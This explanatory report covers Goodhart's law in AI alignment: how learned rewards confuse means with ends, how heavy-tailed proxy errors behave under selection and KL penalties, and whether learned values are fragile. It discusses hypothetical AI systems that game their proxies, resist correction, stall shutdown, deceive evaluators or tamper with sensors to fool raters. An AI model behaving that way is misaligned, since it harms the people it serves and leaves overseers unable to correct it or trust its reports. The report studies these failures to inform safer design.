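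Marklund and colleagues measure how promising a state is by the total future reward the best policy would collect from it, after subtracting the average reward for every step. Compared with the common state, the end scores 19.8 and the means 18.6. The means scores almost as high because it is only one step away from the end.

A proxy confuses means with ends to degree β if, apart from changes of scale, it is a mixture

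V = (1 − β) × true reward + β × promise

With β = 0 the proxy is exactly right. The following figures come from their formulas.

| Degree of confusion β | Proxy reward per step, right policy | Proxy reward per step, staying at the means | True reward per step of the policy with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | −1 | 0.19 |
| 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 18.6 | −1 |

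As β rises past about 0.061, an optimiser switches from doing exactly what people want to doing the worst thing possible.

The frontier is straight again in this case, where the attributes are the fractions of time spent in each state. The possible combinations form a triangle, and one edge joins the best policy to the worst. A slight change in the weights moves the optimum from one of these corners to the other. The guarantee for nearly right weights doesn't apply, because the means has a true weight of −1 and the proxy gives it a positive weight.

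The result also satisfies the 2ε bound. The error that changes the policy is about 1.2, which is small compared with the range of individual rewards, −1 to 20, but about as large as the full range of average rewards a policy can achieve, −1 to 0.19.

Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however small, the best policy under the proxy earns −1 per step once M is large enough and ε is small enough. In their formulas, the policy flips when the degree of confusion reaches roughly 1/M + ε, which is 0.2% when M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000.

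They trace this sensitivity to two properties of the environment:

- Some states pay a high reward, but the system can't visit them often.
- Other states are promising and easy to visit often, but pay well below the average.

### Why reward learning produces the confusion

The standard way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and ask which they prefer. The training procedure assumes that they tend to prefer the clip with more reward. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot on a grid with a treasure in one corner. Under this assumption, people would be indifferent between any two clips in which the robot doesn't reach the treasure, but real people would probably prefer the one in which it gets closer.

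Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the future reward they expect from the state where it ends. They prove that the standard procedure can then learn only the expected future reward. Suppose each comparison is between two single steps from the same state.

1. The starting state is the same in both clips, so its reward cancels out. People's choices depend only on which final state is more promising, and by how much.
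2. The procedure attributes those choices to reward. With unlimited data, it makes the difference in learned reward between the two final states equal to their difference in promise.
3. If chains of such comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward equals the promise everywhere, apart from a constant.

This is complete confusion, with β = 1. In the three-state example, the comparisons available from the common state and from the means connect all three states. If ε is 1/100, the learned reward makes staying at the means the best policy whenever M exceeds about 1.01. The right policy breaks even at M = 1, so the learned reward fails in nearly every case where the end is worth pursuing.

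Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the procedure learns some mixture of reward and promise. Marklund and colleagues say that severe misalignment follows in this case too, but their theorem covers only single steps. In the example a β of 0.06 is harmless, so it matters a great deal how much confusion remains with clips of realistic length.

Designers often reward progress on purpose to speed up learning, and Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 method that does so without changing how policies rank. They also discuss scoring each action by how far it falls short of the best action available in that state. In the example, moving on from the means would score 0 and staying there about −1.19, so the right policy would still score best. But the research they cite found that systems did poorly when the learned scores were only approximately right.

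Another remedy is to change the assumption about how people choose. Van Roy describes a model that has separate terms for reward and promise and learns both from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult.

### How far the result generalises

The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in a broad range of more complex environments, but leave a general theorem to later work. They also say their definition is probably too restrictive for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and promise. They still expect people's anticipation of future reward to heavily influence the learned reward.

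Their best real case is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. An agent that other researchers had trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. The game fits both properties, since finishing the level ends it and the agent can collect the proxy's reward for the top rung repeatedly. But the example doesn't show that the confusion was slight, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that getting stuck in a video game isn't a catastrophe.

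In a hypothetical case, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, and for longer later. A reward function learned from therapists' choices might reward the early exercises for their own sake. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the system might repeat the one-minute exercise forever. Marklund and colleagues expect a well-intentioned provider to notice this and fix it, but the system might then pursue some other step of treatment for its own sake.

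This case depends on a cure ending the reward. If a new patient arrived whenever one left, the system would have much less reason to keep anyone from leaving. The other hypothetical case is harder to fix this way. Suppose people want a system to shut down, and its proxy gives some reward for steps towards shutting down. Shutting down ends all reward, so the system might keep taking such steps and never finish.

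## Checking how rare, large errors behave under selection

The errors in the last two sections had a pattern, such as a missing attribute or a wrong weight. A proxy may also give the wrong score to an occasional outcome. The damage then depends on how large these rare errors get and how strictly someone selects for high scores.

The usual model, which underlies the shrinkage formula, is V = U + X, where X is the error. As before, optimising means keeping only outcomes that score at least a threshold t. Taking the best of N random candidates has much the same effect, since it keeps roughly the top 1/N. The model does not include how an optimiser finds high scores, so it applies to hiring as well as to AI training. For the same reason, it cannot represent any tendency of training to favour some high-scoring outcomes over others.

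### One error in a thousand

Suppose true values follow a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right, except that one candidate in 1,000, chosen at random, scores 10 points too high. The average error is only 0.01, and the correlation between V and U is 0.95. Someone who could see true values would expect the best of 10,000 candidates to be worth about 3.9. Choosing by the proxy goes differently:

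1. About ten of the 10,000 candidates have the error.
2. Those ten score around 10, and the others almost never score above 5, so one of the ten has the highest score.
3. The winner is the best of the ten, because they all have the same error. The best of ten random candidates is worth about 1.5.

If the error had followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation (0.32), the correlation would still have been 0.95, but the chosen candidate would have been worth about 3.7. The problem comes from the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur, and neither the average error nor the correlation measures that.

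| Number of candidates | True value of the best candidate | True value of the one with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 2,500 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

As the pool grows from 100 to 2,500 candidates, the chosen candidate's true value falls (overoptimisation), and then it recovers. In large pools, choosing by the proxy does as well as choosing by true value from a pool a thousandth the size. Compared with choosing by true value from the full pool, choosing by the proxy loses 2.4 points with 10,000 candidates and 1.6 with a million, and the loss shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. Selection eventually overcomes an error with an upper limit, because once all the leading candidates have the full 10 points, only true value can separate them.

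### Why a heavy tail is different

If an error has no upper limit, the true value may never outgrow it. Comparing an outcome worth 1 with an outcome worth 0 shows why. The better one passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − 1, and the worse one needs an error of at least t. The table shows how many times more likely the better one is to pass.

| Distribution of the error | t = 5 | t = 20 | t = 100 |
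|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 110 | 310 million | about 10⁴³ |
| Exponential, average 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ | 1.95 | 1.17 | 1.03 |

When errors follow a bell curve, each extra point of error is much rarer than the last, so an outcome with one more point of true value is much more likely to pass. When errors follow a power law, an error of 100 is nearly as common as an error of 99, so true value hardly affects which outcomes pass. The exponential distribution marks the boundary, since a distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential.

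*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the same contrast in terms of the selected outcomes. If U and X both follow bell curves, an outcome with a very high score usually has a fairly high amount of each, because an extreme amount of either is very unlikely. If both have heavy tails, a very high score usually comes almost entirely from one of them, and at high enough scores that is the one with the heavier tail.

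El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out how this affects the true objective for several pairs of distributions. They call the effect *weak* Goodhart when further optimisation is useless and *strong* Goodhart when the proxy V and the true objective U become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Notation varies between papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write G for the true objective and M for the proxy, and some other authors use V for the true objective and U for the proxy, the reverse of the usage here.

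- *True values spread evenly between 0 and 1, exponential error.* U rises and then levels off, and the correlation among the top scorers becomes exactly zero. From their formula, U settles at about 0.9 if the average error is 0.1, and at about 0.58 if the average error is 1.
- *Bell curves for both.* The correlation among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly, and U keeps rising.
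- *True values spread evenly, power-law error.* U rises, then falls back to 0.5, the average with no selection at all. On the way, the correlation among the top scorers turns negative.
- *Power laws for both.* If the error has the thinner tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the top. If the error has a much thicker tail, the correlation turns negative.

They also tried a log-normal error (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve) numerically. U rose, fell and rose again to a new high, though they warn that the calculation may be unreliable. Even if it is right, the second rise can't last, because a log-normal distribution has a heavy tail and the advantage of better outcomes eventually disappears.

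From these results they draw a rough warning against keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between V and U. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping about half the candidates, and safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The warning is too pessimistic as a general rule, because the formula describes how early selection can go wrong rather than how early it usually does. With bell curves there is no such limit. In one of their own examples with two power laws, the correlation turned negative only when they kept fewer than about one candidate in four million, while the formula puts the limit at one in 256.

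### What a KL penalty fails to prevent

Developers who train a language model to score well on a reward model usually subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the starting model's behaviour. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which for a starting distribution Q and a new distribution P is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs x. The reward model should be fairly accurate near the starting behaviour, so the penalty is meant to keep the language model where the reward model's errors are small.

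Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can't do this job if the proxy's scores have a heavy tail. Some new distribution of outputs then always has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. They construct it by making outputs that score above some level t slightly more common.

Suppose the chance that the starting model's output scores above x is 1/x³. Let the new system behave as before, except that 1% of its outputs score above 1,000. Its average score rises by about 15, and its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.15. If instead one output in 100,000 scores above a million, the average score rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. Making the high-scoring outputs rarer and more extreme in this way keeps reducing the KL divergence needed for the same gain. If the starting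 model's scores had followed a standard bell curve, making 1% of outputs score above 1,000 would have required a KL divergence of about 5,000.

If true value U has a light tail, its average can't rise noticeably while the KL divergence is close to zero, however high the proxy's score goes. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. But they also proved that if U and X are independent, both have light tails and U has no upper limit, then true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

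The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it's more likely that score and KL divergence would grow together, which might let true value grow too. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. A system under such a limit can use more extreme exploits if it exploits less often or lets the quality of its ordinary outputs slip. Once scores are very high, it loses less by giving up quality.

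They then tested whether the scores of real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens (the units of text that language models process) with a small reward model and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, though Starling's result on random strings was ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched directly for strings that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against a normal average of 0.33, but it was very improbable. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

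This is decent evidence about those two reward models, but only indirect evidence about their errors. Light-tailed scores suggest but don't guarantee light-tailed errors, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that open-source reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts.

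Zhang and colleagues therefore created heavy tails artificially by raising a reward model's scores to powers as high as the tenth while keeping their order and signs. Under a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's rating of the outputs rose and then collapsed. Under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which is much harsher on making particular outputs vastly more common, the rating rose and levelled off. Because the transformation preserves the ranking, it would not affect simply selecting the highest-scoring of N outputs, but it did change what training produced.

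They prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits how far the average proxy score can rise. The theorem covers tails that fall off like e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ, which excludes power laws. It bounds only the proxy score, so it doesn't guarantee any true value.

*Chi-squared divergence*, a related measure, does lead to a promise about true value. It is the average of (P(x)/Q(x) − 1)² under the starting distribution. If its value is D, and the error has a standard deviation of σ under the starting distribution, the average error can rise by at most σ√D. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product. So

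rise in U ≥ rise in V − σ√D

whatever the shape of the error, and even if it depends on U. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a result of this kind for reinforcement learning, and reports that chi-squared penalties often achieved higher true reward than KL penalties in its tests.

In the example with one error in 1,000, σ is 0.316. Taking the best of 1,000 candidates gives a D of about 499 and raises the average score by about 7.7, so the formula guarantees a gain in U of at least 0.6. The real gain is 1.4. With 10,000 candidates, σ√D is about 22 but the score rises by only 11.5, so the formula no longer guarantees a gain. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* welcomes the chi-squared result but calls it restrictive in practice, because the new system can't become exponentially more likely than the old one to reach any state, so the old one must already be capable of whatever people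 want.

### Gaining nothing and doing harm

"Catastrophic Goodhart" is a misleading name for much of this. In the same comments, one reader objected that ending up where you started isn't very bad, and imagined an AI company concluding from the theorems that even the worst case does no harm. The objection is correct about the theorems on independent errors. If X is independent of U, a better outcome is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any threshold, so the outcomes that pass are on average at least as good as a random draw, though they may miss nearly all the value that the best outcome would have added.

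The reply was that the starting point may be terrible. For a chatbot, no gain means a system no better aligned than the untrained one. For a superintelligent system, "no selection" might mean putting the world irreversibly into a random state. This is a fair point, but it places all the harm in the starting distribution. A separate argument is needed to show that a random draw from that distribution would be worse than the world as it is today.

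Selection can do harm relative to the starting distribution only if the error depends on the true value. In the first example, one candidate in 1,000 scored 10 points too high. If those candidates all have true values below −2, the correlation between V and U is still 0.95, but the best of 10,000 by the proxy has a true value of about −2, much worse than a random candidate. Because the error has an upper limit, a candidate with a high enough true value would eventually outscore them, but that would take around 10¹⁵ candidates.

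Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence and sorted the possible results into four.

| Outcome | Correlation of V and U among top scorers | True value as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
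| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

The 2025 paper uses "strong" Goodhart for a worse outcome than El-Mhamdi and Hoang did in 2024. They classed evenly spread true values with a power-law error as strong because of the negative correlation. The 2025 paper classes the same case as weak because U returns to its average, not its minimum. It also writes the basic equation once with the error on the other side, as G = M + ξ, but its results use M = G + ξ, which is V = U + X in this report's notation.

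Majka and El-Mhamdi's first case has U and X following a joint bell curve, with any degree of dependence between them. Let a be the variance of U, b the variance of X and c their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. The average true value of outcomes that score above a high threshold t is then approximately

t × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

The assumption that U varies more than X makes the shrinkage factor positive. U therefore rises without limit while the correlation among the top scorers falls to zero, which is benign Goodhart. If U has variance 1 and X has variance 0.25, the factor is 0.8 when they are independent. A covariance of 0.25 lowers it to about 0.71, and a covariance of −0.25 raises it to 1.

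This agrees with Garrabrant's counterexample to Goodhart's Curse. Since a + c is the covariance of U and V, selection under a joint bell curve does harm only if the proxy was negatively correlated with true value from the start. Anyone with a modest amount of data would notice such a correlation.

The second case lacks this protection. True values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and minimum 0. The error follows a power law overall, but tends to be much larger when the true value is small. Very high scores therefore almost always come from large errors on outcomes of little value. The result is strong Goodhart, in which raising the threshold pushes the average true value from 1 towards 0 and leaves it worse than at the start.

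As the score threshold rises, average true value falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for large x, outcomes that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. With a lighter tail, 1/x⁴, the average is about 0.00000001. But a score above 100 is also 10,000 times rarer with the lighter tail, so reaching it takes much stricter selection. The difference disappears when selection is equally strict. Once the threshold is high enough for the formulas to apply, keeping the top one in a million leaves an average true value of about 0.000001 under either tail. A light tail therefore gives little protection when the largest errors belong to the worst outcomes.

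El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that the harm can be unlimited. In their worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, U, so checking its average and spread would not reveal a problem. But its tail is slightly heavier where U is lower, and U has no minimum. Selection favours the outcomes with the heaviest tail of error, so U falls without limit as selection tightens.

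### Whether errors are independent

Assuming independence makes proofs easier, but the assumption is hard to believe for a powerful optimiser. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gave the example of smiles on human-looking faces, which are ordinarily a good sign of happy people. They would not be a good sign in a world with far more lifeless imitations of people than actual people. The error would then result from the makeup of that world rather than from random noise.

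Other researchers had found that true quality falls when a system optimises a reward model hard enough. This would not happen if errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, and the scores that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed. They conclude that error and true value probably depend on each other, perhaps because people dislike whatever makes the reward model overrate an output. They allow for other explanations, such as heavier-tailed errors in the other researchers' reward models.

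They also show that even a slight dependence between the error and the true value can spoil the good result. Let the value U follow a standard bell curve, and let the error X follow an independent bell curve with a variance of 4. Hard selection then makes U as high as you like. But if the error is removed whenever U is above 1 or below −1, so that the proxy is exactly right about every outstanding outcome, hard selection achieves little, because only mediocre outcomes have errors that can lift them over a high threshold. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of U as 0. It should be 1, because a bell-curve error still favours the better of the mediocre outcomes, but the example still shows that reducing a proxy's errors for good outcomes only can make the proxy worse to optimise.

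Feedback is another source of dependence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users come to want whatever it shows them. The measure used to choose the algorithm's settings underestimated this effect but still had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. Among 100,000 random settings, the highest real satisfaction was 56,539. The setting that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, had a real satisfaction of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that the simulation is too simple to support many conclusions about real platforms, but it shows how an ordinary mistake about people could produce a rare, enormous error where the measure is highest.

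### Whether to cap optimisation because nobody can find the breaking point

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these results to argue for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective, and the objective never fully captures what its developers want. There is always some error.
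2. Whether optimisation stays useful depends on the tail of that error compared with the tail of the true objective.
3. Nobody can write down the true objective, so nobody can know the tail of the error.
4. The point where optimisation becomes harmful therefore can't be located in advance.
5. For capable, autonomous systems, going past that point could mean an irreversible loss of control, so developers should stop well short of it, either by ending training early or by restricting the model's capacity.

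The weakest step in Maier and colleagues' argument is one they add between the third and the fourth, that strong Goodhart is a plausible default. They reason that the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves out. That makes large errors more believable, but they acknowledge that the theorems cover particular distributions, and not knowing the shape of a tail is no evidence that it is heavy. A heavy tail is also not enough for harm. If the error is independent of true value, the result is wasted effort, so the argument works only if the largest errors fall on bad outcomes. They argue for this separately, on the grounds that optimisation rewards systems for resisting correction, but then their conclusion depends mostly on that claim rather than on the tail results.

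The claim that nobody can find the breaking point in advance is more persuasive. In the example with one error in 1,000, a random check of 500 candidates would find no errors about 60% of the time. The developers would then estimate σ as zero, and the chi-squared formula would put no limit on how hard they could optimise. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates a tail for each prompt from the scores of sampled answers, and uses it to decide how strongly to favour the highest scores. In the paper's tests, this mostly avoided the decline that came from always taking the top answer. But the method estimates the tail of the scores, not of the errors, and the paper uses "heavy tail" to mean that many answers score close to the maximum. The method therefore doesn't provide the information about rare errors that the developers lack.

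"In advance" matters here, though, because someone who looked at the top twenty candidates in a pool of 10,000 would find the inflated scores straight away. Developers can often increase selection pressure in steps, examine the top candidates, and stop when they get worse. This works only if people can recognise a bad outcome and undo the first failure. A company choosing which website changes to launch can do both. Developers may be unable to do either with a system that might deceive its evaluators or resist correction, and Maier and colleagues are most concerned about these cases.

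Even there, the argument supports a cap but doesn't show where to put it. Developers who don't know the breaking point can't tell whether a given cap lies below it, and a cap far below it gives up real gains. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that with some proxies, a sufficiently constrained agent would do better than the status quo, even though a sufficiently capable agent pursuing the same kind of proxy would cause a catastrophe. But the theorem doesn't establish which constraint is sufficient. The case for a cap therefore depends on how bad and how permanent the failure would be, compared with the gains lost by stopping early.

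## Judging whether learned values contain the dangerous errors

The theorems so far identify errors that would be ruinous, but they leave open how likely training is to produce them.

### Faces without noses

The best-known argument for optimism comes from Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She argues that Yudkowsky's examples show only that value doesn't survive the loss of a whole component. A face with no nose hardly looks like a face, so by the same reasoning human faces are fragile too. But a child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, while systems that have learned from photographs almost never do. Grace showed eight unselected faces from This Person Does Not Exist, a website of computer-generated portraits, and all had noses, though she said she had once seen a face made of neon green goo. She thinks leaving out boredom is likewise a mistake people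 make when they write down human values from memory, which was closer to the plan for giving AI values in 2009 than it is now.

Grace also doubts that an AI's values need to be exactly right. People probably differ somewhat in their values even after long reflection, and one person might end up with different values depending on how the reflection went. A future run by an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than one run by some other human. The AI's values only need to be close enough to human values, but nobody knows how close that is.

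She expects the distance to be small and to shrink with more data. The exception is a system that only pretends to have the values its developers wanted, because its real values could be almost anything. She also couldn't think of a slight difference that would be disastrous. An AI might have a slightly different concept of justice, or value satisfaction a little too much relative to joy, but it is hard to see why either would ruin the future.

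She is probably right about differences of that kind. If total value is a weighted sum of good things and every weight is within 10% of the true one, at least 82% of the attainable value survives, as shown earlier. But a learned model can be wrong in other ways.

### Sampling faces and searching for them

One reply is that an image generator is the wrong comparison. The system behind the website has a generator network, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator network, which learns to tell those images from real photographs. The website shows samples from the generator. Someone who instead searched for the image that the discriminator rates as most face-like would probably find something horrifying. An AI that picks the future with the highest score uses its learned values the way this search uses the discriminator.

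A small calculation shows how the same model can look excellent in one use and fail in the other. Suppose a generator produces green goo once in a million images, and a learned score wrongly rates the goo one point above an ordinary face. The Boltzmann formula multiplies each image's probability by e^(k × score), where k is the optimising power, so the share of goo depends on k as follows:

| Optimising power k | Share of images that are goo |
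|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

Looking at a few thousand samples at k = 0 would almost certainly reveal nothing wrong.

Grace's defenders answer that nobody makes portraits by maximising a discriminator's score, and nobody has to make plans that way either. A planner could generate plans like the ones people make and only mildly favour those that score well. But this limits how good the plans can be. A typical human essay isn't great, and the most probable text under a language model may be one word repeated over and over. To get an essay better than any in the training data, a developer has to optimise for some judgement of quality. Reaching a very good future would require the same, since most such futures would probably look strange to people today.

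The faces are therefore decent evidence that a learned model won't leave out something as obvious as a nose, but much weaker evidence that the model is safe to maximise.

Adversarial examples support the pessimists more directly. These are inputs, such as images, that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* draws the lesson that a network we think has learned to recognise birds may have learned "a squiggly alien set" of images, which includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds. People usually find these images by searching for ones that fool the network, but an AI that maximises a learned score would also be searching, and could find similar errors without trying to fool anything.

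On the other hand, nobody knows what picture would most strongly activate the parts of a human brain that recognise faces, and it might look just as odd. Human judgement may also fail under unlimited search. If it does, it is unfair to conclude that learned values are much worse than human ones.

Faces are also easier to judge than values. Anyone can see that green goo isn't a face, so people can label such an image correctly and use the label to fix the model. People are much worse at telling whether a complicated plan would have good results. Their mistakes would affect both the training data and any later check of what the model learned.

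### How low the average error has to be

Developers usually judge a reward model by its error on examples kept out of training. Let D be the distribution those examples come from, and e the average size of the gap between V and U under D. Whether a small e guarantees a small loss depends on how well D covers the outcomes an optimiser could reach.

- Suppose every feasible outcome has a probability of at least q under D. The gap can't exceed e/q anywhere, because a larger gap at a single outcome would push the average above e.
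- By the 2ε bound, maximising the proxy then loses at most 2e/q compared with the best outcome.
- If there are 1,000 equally likely outcomes and e is 0.0001, the loss is at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a million outcomes, the same guarantee requires an e of 0.0000001.

A low enough average error therefore guarantees a small loss. But no fixed level of error is low enough for every D, because a large error at a rare enough outcome hardly changes the average. This matters for language models because the examples come mostly from texts that people or existing systems would write, whereas an optimiser could produce texts that almost never appear among them.

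The guarantee improves if developers limit the optimisation. If the new system makes no outcome more than N times as likely as it was under D, its average error is at most N × e. Choosing the best of N samples always meets this condition. If e is 0.001, choosing the best of 16 gives an average error of at most 0.016. Choosing the best of 1,000 raises the limit to 1, which is the whole scale, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. The accuracy a reward model needs therefore depends on how hard developers will optimise against it.

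The usual remedy is to collect new ratings of whatever the optimised system does and retrain the reward model, which moves D towards the outcomes that the optimiser has reached. This can make the reward model look better than it is. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), point out that earlier work had mostly measured how well agents did when they trained alongside the reward function. They used learned reward functions to train new agents from scratch, and found failures both in small environments with finitely many states and in simulated control tasks. Presumably people's feedback had corrected the errors that the first agent ran into, but the new agents ran into others. So an agent's success is weaker evidence than it seems that its reward function captured the goal.

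### Accuracy against capability

An optimiser also has to be able to reach the outcomes where its proxy is wrong. Good things that usually go together, like a factory's output and its workers' health, may continue to do so unless an optimiser is capable enough to produce one without the other.

If so, each level of capability has its own margin of error, within which a flawed proxy still leads to good outcomes. The margin shrinks as systems become more capable, but their models of human values also become more accurate. The outcome then depends on whether the error shrinks faster than the margin.

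The limit of N × e gives a rough idea of the pace this could require. To keep the average error below a fixed level while N grows tenfold, developers must cut e tenfold. If e falls with the square root of the amount of data, as it does for many statistical estimates, they need a hundred times as much data, which would be hard to keep up for long. This calculation is pessimistic because it allows for the errors being exactly where the optimiser will search. If the errors are scattered roughly at random and never very large, much less data would be enough.

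Some pessimists reply that things can go wrong in many more ways than they can go right, so optimists have the burden of proof. This isn't very persuasive, because the number of ways something can happen doesn't tell us how probable it is. Evidence about the two rates would be more useful. Markets may provide some, since companies already optimise for sales and good reviews, and we can ask how far their products differ from what well-informed buyers would want. It would also help to know whether people can still judge finished work accurately as tasks get harder.

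### Errors that more data doesn't remove

More data reduces an error only if some of the data contradicts it. Suppose people rate situations partly by what sensors report. In nearly all the training examples, situations that look good to the raters really are good, so a reward model that has learned "looks good to the raters" will have almost no error on these examples. But a capable AI could tamper with the sensors so that a disaster looks fine, and this reward model would give it the highest rating.

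This answers Grace's challenge to describe a disastrous difference that training could plausibly leave in place. The difference is slight by the measure developers can see, the error on their data, but it spans nearly the whole scale at the outcome that matters.

More data can make matters worse. Suppose the raters are fooled in one case in 10,000. Out of a million ratings, about 100 conflict with the true objective, while none conflicts with "looks good to the raters". A procedure that fits the ratings as closely as possible will favour the wrong function, and with more confidence as the number of ratings grows. Marklund and colleagues' result about means and ends is similar: a system with unlimited data learned to value promise instead of reward. Grace's expectation that errors shrink with data is reasonable for random mistakes, but not for systematic ones like these.

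Developers can stage cases in which the sensors mislead the raters, and label those cases correctly. This helps with the kinds of deception the developers think of.

Researchers can also test what a model learns from examples that fit two explanations. They show it choices in which a deep value and a superficial feature always go together, then separate the two. For instance, after seeing a person always choose the answer that is both more honest and more formal, the model might have to predict whether that person would prefer an honest, casual answer or a dishonest, formal one. In a test of this type, nine widely used language models tended to follow the superficial preferences, and larger models were not reliably better. This is a bad sign for how models generalise from human choices, but it doesn't show how much would be lost by optimising what they had learned, since most superficial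 preferences are harmless.

### Close by which measure

"Looks good to the raters" and "is good" are close together if we measure distance by fit to the data, but far apart in meaning. Some critics of Grace's argument thought this was the real problem. Two situations that people consider similar may be far apart in a network's internal representation, and nobody knows how to write down the human sense of similarity. On this view, we should ask which measures of distance make values fragile rather than whether values are fragile.

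Others objected that a measure of distance isn't enough. They described fragility as how much the value of the final outcome changes when the motivations of those who shape it change. This sensitivity depends on everything else about the situation. A maximiser with slightly wrong values may cause a disaster where a quantilizer with the same values would not. Two people could agree on how wrong an AI's values are but disagree about fragility, because one imagines a single system taking over quickly and the other imagines many systems that people keep adjusting.

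A toy model shows how the two views fit together. Suppose that near the best outcome, where x and y are both 0, true value is U = 1 − 10x² − 0.1y². If an error in the proxy moves the chosen outcome by 0.3 in the x direction, the loss is 0.9. If it moves the outcome the same distance in the y direction, the loss is 0.009, a hundred times smaller. Facts about the situation enter the model as limits on which outcomes are reachable. Suppose that physical limits, laws or a cautious design keep x at 0. The optimiser can then err only in the y direction, where errors do little harm, so the same values are no longer fragile.

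The sensitivity view seems more useful for judging Yudkowsky's claim, because it shows how much the answer depends on who or what controls the future. He required only that a worthwhile future be shaped by something that had inherited human values in detail. An AI with rather inaccurate values might meet this condition if it accepted correction and asked before doing anything irreversible, because human values would still shape the future. Grace's optimism also rests partly on people being able to correct AI systems as they go.

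### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't settle it

We could estimate how likely a bad proxy is by assuming that training favours simple functions, and there is some evidence that it does. A standard version of this assumption, called a *simplicity prior*, gives a function a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so each extra bit halves the weight. A function that is exactly right except for a spike at one strange outcome would seem to need a longer program than one without the spike, and so to be less likely.

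But simplicity depends on the language, as Cross and colleagues object, and here the language is a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). We can make the probability of any particular function as high or as low as we like by our choice of machine.

Suppose that in one language "is good" takes 1,000 bits to write and "looks good to the raters" takes 1,020. "Is good" is then about a million times more likely. In another language, which has a short word for the raters' approval, "looks good to the raters" might take 20 bits while "is good" still takes 1,000. "Looks good to the raters" is then more likely by a factor of 2⁹⁸⁰. Data would normally correct a bad choice of language, but not if both functions fit the data equally well.

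Even in a fixed language, spikes are hard to dismiss. The following estimate is not in Cross and colleagues' paper. Suppose there are 2ᵐ outcomes. It takes m bits to specify a spike's location and c bits to specify the instruction to add it, so a proxy with one particular spike gets 2^−(m+c) times the weight of the true objective. But there are 2ᵐ places to put a spike, so together these proxies get 2⁻ᶜ times its weight. If c is 10, that is about one in a thousand, however many outcomes there are. The proxy in Cross and colleagues' proof, which has its spike on the worst outcome, may therefore be extremely unlikely even though a spike somewhere is not. Testing rules out only the proxies whose spikes fall on the tested outcomes.

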